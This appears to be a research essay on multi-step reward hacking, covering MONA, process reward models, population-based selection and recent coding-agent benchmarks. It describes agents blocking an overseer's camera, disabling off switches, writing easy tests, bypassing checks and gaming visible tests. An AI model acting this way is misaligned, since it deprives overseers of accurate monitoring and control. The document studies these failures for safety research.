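| Finishes the task personally, for real or in a simulator | 0, unless the agent can steer the overseer into the exploit |
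| Has the agent finish in a simulator | 0.2 and rising, if the simulator includes the camera's weakness |
| Has the agent finish for real | 0.2 and rising, as in ordinary RL |

The prediction market is hard to classify because nobody checks the outcome before giving approval, but good forecasters could still anticipate the high reward without anyone asking whether it was deserved.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from trained classifiers. The approval was one classifier's predicted probability of intended behaviour minus another's predicted probability of hacking. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it had hardly learned to do anything, and the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval leaks.

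Language-model developers often use step rewards that do depend on outcomes. A process reward model scores the individual steps of an answer, but the name covers two different things. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, some of these models judge whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the answer will end up correct, which makes them value functions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two common ways of labelling a step from *K* sampled continuations:

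$$\hat{y}^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ correct}] \qquad\quad \hat{y}^{\text{hard}} = \max_k\, \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ correct}]$$

Suppose honest attempts at a problem always fail, but a setup leads to an exploit that passes the checker 20% of the time. The soft label for the setup averages 0.2. With eight continuations, the setup receives a hard label of 1 in 83% of cases. Soft labels resemble SARSA's values, while hard labels resemble Q-learning's because a single successful continuation is enough for a label of 1.

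*SCAN* (2025) describes the same gap as a source of noise, because a model trained on such labels learns how likely the model that wrote the continuations is to succeed, not whether the step is right. For a setup this is worse than noise, because the step may look pointless to a reader and still get a high label for what it makes possible.

Other methods use value estimates by design. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) rewards each step by its advantage under a separate "prover" policy. If the prover exploited more often than the agent, these rewards would overstate the value of preparing, just as off-policy data can. *TRACE* (2026) rewards each of an agent's tool calls by how much the estimated value changes across the call, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) learns its step rewards from an objective over whole episodes. These methods are meant to speed up credit,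 which is an advantage for legitimate work. But using such rewards in MONA would undo its protection, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes".

A judgement of the step itself is a better source of step scores. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets its scores from a general-purpose model that hasn't been trained on the task's outcomes. However, it adds them to the usual outcome-based advantage, so a setup would still get its full share of the final score. To prevent the hack, the judgement would have to replace the later reward.

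When a judge provides the rewards, an agent can learn to raise its scores without doing the task better. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent for video-editing tasks received a judge's score for each turn as well as a reward for the outcome. After update 30, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcomes got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 helped, but that leaves the outcome as the only reward, which is the opposite of what MONA needs. *Stop Summation* (2025) found a similar problem when training added up the scores of all later steps. The model produced more high-scoring "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution. MONA wouldn't add up later scores, but it would still reward an individual step that the judge scored highly.

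### Selection can restore a longer horizon

Developers can also restore the credit without changing the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next step, so it is a very short setup. All the learners had γ = 0 and should have defected.

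Agents trained with plain REINFORCE defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection took longer-term reward into account, although each agent's learning rule was as short-sighted as before. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate.

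Part of the explanation is that selection depends on the results of more than one step. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with a second layer of REINFORCE, cooperation appeared only if that layer added up rewards over more than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it used the results of a single step. They suggest that this comes from a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before and is receiving the benefit.

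Q-learning with γ = 0 could make the same mistake without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time. Whenever defecting looked better, the agent switched to it, gained half a point once, and then lost half a point on every repeat until cooperation looked better again. The agent always defected without a specially chosen initial memory and state, so the result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. The failure also depends on the state being hidden from the agent.

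The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of what it set up. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster.

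The same thing could happen with the camera. Suppose a developer trains twenty agents with γ = 0, and one of them still covers the camera and exploits it. Over 100 test episodes, that agent averages about 1.9 and the others about 1.0, while luck shifts each average by only about 0.14. If the developer keeps the agent with the highest total, they select for the setup even though training gave it no credit.

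### When a supervisor changes the action

So far the camera has affected the reward. A supervisor might instead replace the agent's action, which changes how the choice of learning algorithm matters. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved what several algorithms converge to in this case.

Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, because its target ignores whether the supervisor would allow the best next action. The "virtual" version of SARSA uses the next action the policy would choose and behaves like Q-learning. The "empirical" version uses the next action actually taken, so it avoids states where it expects interference, though it ignores interference with the present action. Methods that score whole policies by their total reward take all interference into account.

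In the researchers' test, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Finishing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before a real attempt, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives −3. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 runs.

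| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | For real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves well | Exploits |

Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep what scores well, found the highest-reward and most worrying solution. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's policy is preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see what is wrong with it.

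They also ran 15 trials of a grid task in which the agent can disable its off switch before a supervisor uses it. Disabling the switch is a setup in the sense used here. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies learned to disable it, while Q-learning and virtual SARSA did not. In another task, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank it because they ignored the changes to their actions, which was a mistake in this task.

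This reverses the earlier result, in which Q-learning was the method most likely to value a setup. Suppose the exploit would pay 2 even with the camera uncovered, but a supervisor watching through the camera replaces 95% of attempts with a normal ending. For an agent that always tries the exploit, the uncovered state is worth 1.05, so covering the camera first gains 0.85 after subtracting the 0.1 it takes to do so. Empirical SARSA and full returns would both learn this. Q-learning values the uncovered state at 2 because it learns from the few attempts that get through, so covering the camera appears only to lose 0.1.

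That protection depends on which action the log records. If it records the action the agent intended instead of the one that took place, the supervisor becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to cover the camera too.

### What short-sighted training gives up

These settings affect any action that sets up a later reward, not just hacks. If the agent spent an hour writing a useful tool instead of covering the camera, with the same initial penalty of 0.1 and the same later gain of 1, every number in the opening table would stay the same. Training with γ = 0 would discourage building the tool too, and under MONA the agent would build it only if the overseer recognized its value.

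Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. But "optimal" here is defined by the reward the agent observes. In the running example, that approval would be 2 for the covered camera and 1 for the uncovered one, so the approval itself would credit the setup and MONA would learn the hack. They also prove a more useful result. If approval reflects how well a human expert would do from the next state, MONA gets at least as much reward as copying the expert. If that expert never uses the exploit, covering the camera earns no extra approval, and the agent can still improve on the expert one step at a time.

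The argument for accepting this drawback depends on hacks that nobody can detect. Ordinary training can find plans that no overseer understands, and when the reward is flawed, some of those plans will score well despite being bad. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects may favour those it misses, which Farquhar and colleagues compare to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. MONA gives the agent no incentive to find a setup that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful.

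The case against MONA is that most preparation is legitimate, and the overseer may find the best of it hard to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's "move 37", which experts at first took for a mistake. The overseer also has to predict what an agent in ordinary training would learn from experience. If developers can see the hacks, correcting the reward is easier, and in 2025 the researchers themselves recommended better monitoring over MONA for systems at the time.

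Whether MONA is a good trade depends mainly on the overseer. Suppose that 99 of every 100 profitable setups are legitimate, and that the overseer recognises 80% of those and never approves the hack. MONA then loses about 20 useful setups for each hack it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if the hack does at least about 20 times as much harm as a typical useful setup does good. That makes it a poor trade for an agent that writes routine code, unless the hack is something like disabling the monitor that would have caught the next hack.

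## What have experiments on multi-step reward hacking shown?

The most direct evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who trained agents on three tasks in which an early step can make a later reward easier to get than it should be. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, which trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's approval. Ordinary training led to the hack in all three tasks. MONA prevented it unless the approval depended on outcomes or was very inaccurate.

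| Task | Setup | Exploit | Learning algorithm | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-writing | Write tests that are correct but too easy | Write code that passes them without solving the problem | Policy gradients on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 |
| Loan decisions | Hint at the applicant's nationality | Use the hint to decide | Policy gradients on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 |
| Camera | Block the camera | Push in both boxes | Tabular value iteration, and PPO in a separate test | 10 for PPO |

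### Tests written to be easy

In the test-writing task, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes the code. A frozen language model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counts a tenth as much as the code reward. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

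The model scored higher on its own tests with ordinary training than with MONA, but its code did worse on held-out tests. Both kinds of training sometimes produced the hack by chance, so the model trained with MONA didn't avoid it merely by never trying it.

The example transcripts suggest that the setup came before the exploit. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and wrong solutions that passed them. In the running example, by contrast, the exploit rate rises first. Easy tests can earn credit before the exploit appears because they also raise the pass rate of genuine but imperfect solutions. Writing them also loses no reward at the first step, because the rating doesn't measure coverage.

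MONA stops the code's reward from reaching the step where the model writes the tests. It doesn't penalise easy tests, so easy and thorough tests earn the same reward if both are correct. In the second step, the model can still use a single-step hack by writing code that fits those particular tests instead of solving the problem.

### A hint that worked before training

In the synthetic loan applications, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training exceeded it. To check whether nationality explained the difference, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's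 hardly changed. The monitor for mentions of nationality gave both agents almost no penalty, averaging below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of that penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hinted at nationality instead of stating it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which limited what it explored. Credit can only strengthen a setup that the model sometimes produces, and here the model's earlier tendencies seem to have mattered more than the monitor.

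The appendix separates the two steps of the hack. The researchers gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model, let that model decide, and calculated how much of the agent's reward depended on making the decision itself:

$$\frac{R_{\text{own decision}} - R_{\text{frozen model's decision}}}{R_{\text{own decision}}}$$

This figure was about 50% for MONA, because the agent wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them. Under ordinary training, it started low and rose to a similar level. The untrained decision-maker already responded to the hints, so the first hack needed less coordination than the later one. In the running example's terms, the exploit rate was high from the start, so the setup was worth learning immediately.

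Hacking came back under MONA when a frozen model's loan decision served as approval for the summary, because the first step's own reward then included the outcome. The training algorithm still passed no reward back from the second step to the first.

### How far ahead the camera agent has to look

For the camera puzzle, Farquhar and colleagues mainly used value iteration, which calculates values from a complete model of the grid instead of learning them from episodes. It starts with every value at zero and repeats the update

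$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

where *s*′ is the next state. This is Q-learning's target without sampling noise or a learning rate, so after *M* repetitions the agent takes account of *M* steps of reward. The researchers varied *M* from 1, which is MONA, to 50, the length of an episode.

The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, plus varying amounts of random noise. With accurate approval, the agent did the intended task at a horizon of 1 and became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without hacking at some horizons. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Very noisy approval was worse than none for preventing the hack at a horizon of 1, since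 random errors can reward blocking the camera.

The safe range of horizons depended on the length of the setup. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to use one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further it could look ahead without hacking. Larger grids lengthened both the hack and the intended task, so the agent needed a longer horizon for either. A developer who doesn't know the hack in advance can't use these results to choose a safe horizon.

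Value iteration leaves out most of the difficulties described in earlier sections, such as random returns and the risk that the agent stops preparing before it discovers the exploit. The results therefore show when the hack is the best plan within a given horizon, but not how easily an agent would learn it from experience.

### PPO and the released data

PPO does learn from experience, and it also found the hack. Over ten trials with a neural-network policy, ordinary PPO converged to blocking the camera and MONA converged to the intended behaviour. In his later reproduction, Heath gives the final rates from the data that the original researchers released:

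| | Hacked | Did the intended task | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with PPO | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the original runs produced, but they don't come from a new full-length run. Heath did rerun the value-iteration experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues used the PPO implementation in the software library Stable-Baselines3 but don't report λ or the discount. Heath reports that the discount in their published notebook is 1.0, so the original PPO training apparently didn't shrink later rewards. Heath doesn't give λ either, but the library's default is 0.95. With that value, a TD error ten steps after the camera is blocked would have a weight of 0.60, so credit could have reached the setup through the later rewards, the critic, or both.

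Farquhar and colleagues also started PPO from a policy that always hacked and then trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended task from scratch. The published plot shows the best of three trials, but the others were similar. Because this agent already hacked, MONA's success here can't be explained by its keeping the agent away from the hack. MONA also avoids the noise from later steps that caused the slow unlearning calculated earlier for REINFORCE, because it credits the blocking move only with that move's own reward and approval.

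Heath's best agent with learned approval did the intended task in 11.9% of episodes and never hacked, but it trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes if each ran to the 50-step limit. None of the other learned-approval settings led to strong hacking either, but the longest run had only 3,072 steps and most settings had a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at the task is unlikely to be able to hack it.

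### A profitable strategy that training didn't keep

Farquhar and colleagues tried a fourth task, in which ordinary training did not produce the expected hack. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. They expected the agents to bid up to their limits under MONA, which trained them on one auction at a time.

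Under both methods, the agents ended up bidding to their limits. The ordinary agents found several ways to coordinate during training, and their rewards rose when they did, but the coordination didn't last. The researchers blame the much longer episodes and both agents learning at once. The game may also be responsible, since either agent can gain in the short term by outbidding a partner who holds back. So agents may not keep a multi-step strategy even when it earns more and training covers the whole episode.

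In the tasks where ordinary training did produce a hack, the second half of the hack was easier to learn. The loan model already responded to hints, the test-writing model was being trained to pass its own tests anyway, and the camera agent was being trained to push boxes into the hole. Writing easy tests or blocking the camera increased the reward for behaviour the agent was already learning. None of these tasks resembles the running example with a starting exploit rate of 1%, where preparing loses reward until the agent has learned a separate exploit that it seldom tries.

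### No comparison of the estimator alone

Multi-step reward hacking appeared under exact bootstrapping, PPO and policy gradients on a language model. Each produced a hack without the other two, so a developer can't rule out this kind of hack by avoiding just one of them.

It doesn't follow that the three are equally prone to hacking, because the experiments always changed something other than the method of estimating returns.

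| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training and MONA | Which later rewards count towards a step |
| Camera horizons from 1 to 50 | Which later rewards count towards a step |
| Rated approval and approval from a frozen model's decisions | The reward for the first step |
| Value iteration and PPO | The estimator, but also sampling, exploration and the use of a neural network |

The first two comparisons change the objective, as a discount or a fixed horizon does. None of the experiments described here changed λ, or replaced bootstrapped targets with full returns, while keeping the task, reward and discount the same. Langlois and Everitt's off-switch experiment came closer because it ran different algorithms on the same task, but those algorithms handled a supervisor's interventions differently and so optimized different objectives.

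There is also no clear case of a hack learned from full returns alone. Value iteration bootstraps at every step, and PPO partly bootstraps at its usual settings. The language-model experiments trained a separate value model at ten times the policy's learning rate, but Farquhar and colleagues keep the other details of the algorithm private. Credit for the easy tests came from the full return if the value model served only as a baseline, but came partly from the value model if its estimates also entered the targets.

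### Hacking in longer tasks

The language-model episodes in these experiments have two steps, while agents in use today may take hundreds. Several evaluations from 2026 measured hacking in longer tasks, but they tested finished models and didn't train any.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and software on 20 large programming tasks, with five attempts at each, for a total of 1,300 attempts. A language-model judge reviewed the records and flagged apparent exploit attempts in 13.8% of the attempts. In 132 attempts (10.2%), the agent submitted work that deliberately bypassed the checks, but none of these earned any reward. Before releasing the tasks, the researchers had used agents to look for exploits and had fixed the 12 they found. The true rates may be higher, because the judge can't detect an exploit that leaves no trace.

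Several of the exploit attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, so current agents can carry out long sequences of this kind. But the exploit attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. The 132 failed bypasses would have earned no reward in training, but a successful hack would be rewarded sooner than an honest solution, so any setting that gives less credit to actions further from the reward would favour the hack.

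*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured success in two ways on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check whether the same features work together. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

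Most of this gap probably isn't reward hacking in the sense used here. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Usually, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together, which could mean the task was too hard. If agents were taking advantage of missing tests, adding visible tests for combinations of features should reduce the gap. Adding these tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database, but increased it by 25 points for a compiler and made little difference on several other tasks.

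One of the clear exploits arose when an outer program asked the agent for many versions and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. In one run, the agent had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program kept a version that gamed the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The model's weights never changed, so the hack was favoured by selection among complete results, as in the population-based training described earlier, and not by credit to individual steps.

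### Why finished models don't reveal the path of credit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of training. It tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that require a series of tool calls, and used activity logs to identify exploits. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and initial training, but their developers then trained V3 mostly on example responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning.

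| | Exploit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 10.0% to 18.5% |

The difference was similar in all four groups of tasks, at 12 to 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that something in R1-Zero's later training made exploits more common, but Thaman notes that all of that training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning. We can learn even less about the estimator from this comparison. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, mainly on maths and coding problems that the model answers in a single response. The model made no tool calls in that training, so it couldn't have been credited for the early tool calls in these hacks. R1-Zero more likely carried over a general tendency to take shortcuts, or worked out the hack during the test.

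The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the second explanation. In 72% of the exploit episodes from models that show their reasoning, the model explicitly argued for the exploit, usually as a sensible way to save effort. A model that can plan like this could take a preparatory step that training never rewarded. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused a model's behaviour, so this doesn't prove that the models planned their hacks.

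Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains. Rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task was the first that the agent couldn't check for itself, because the grader used hidden data or measurements. The jump may reflect the difficulty of verifying the work more than the number of steps. Neither explanation depends on how training assigned credit to earlier actions.

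The agent program used to run a model can also matter. Desai and colleagues examined a sample of failed attempts and found that reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 57% with another. Because these are shares of failures, they don't directly compare how often the model tried to hack. But the model was the same in both cases, so differences in training can't explain the gap.
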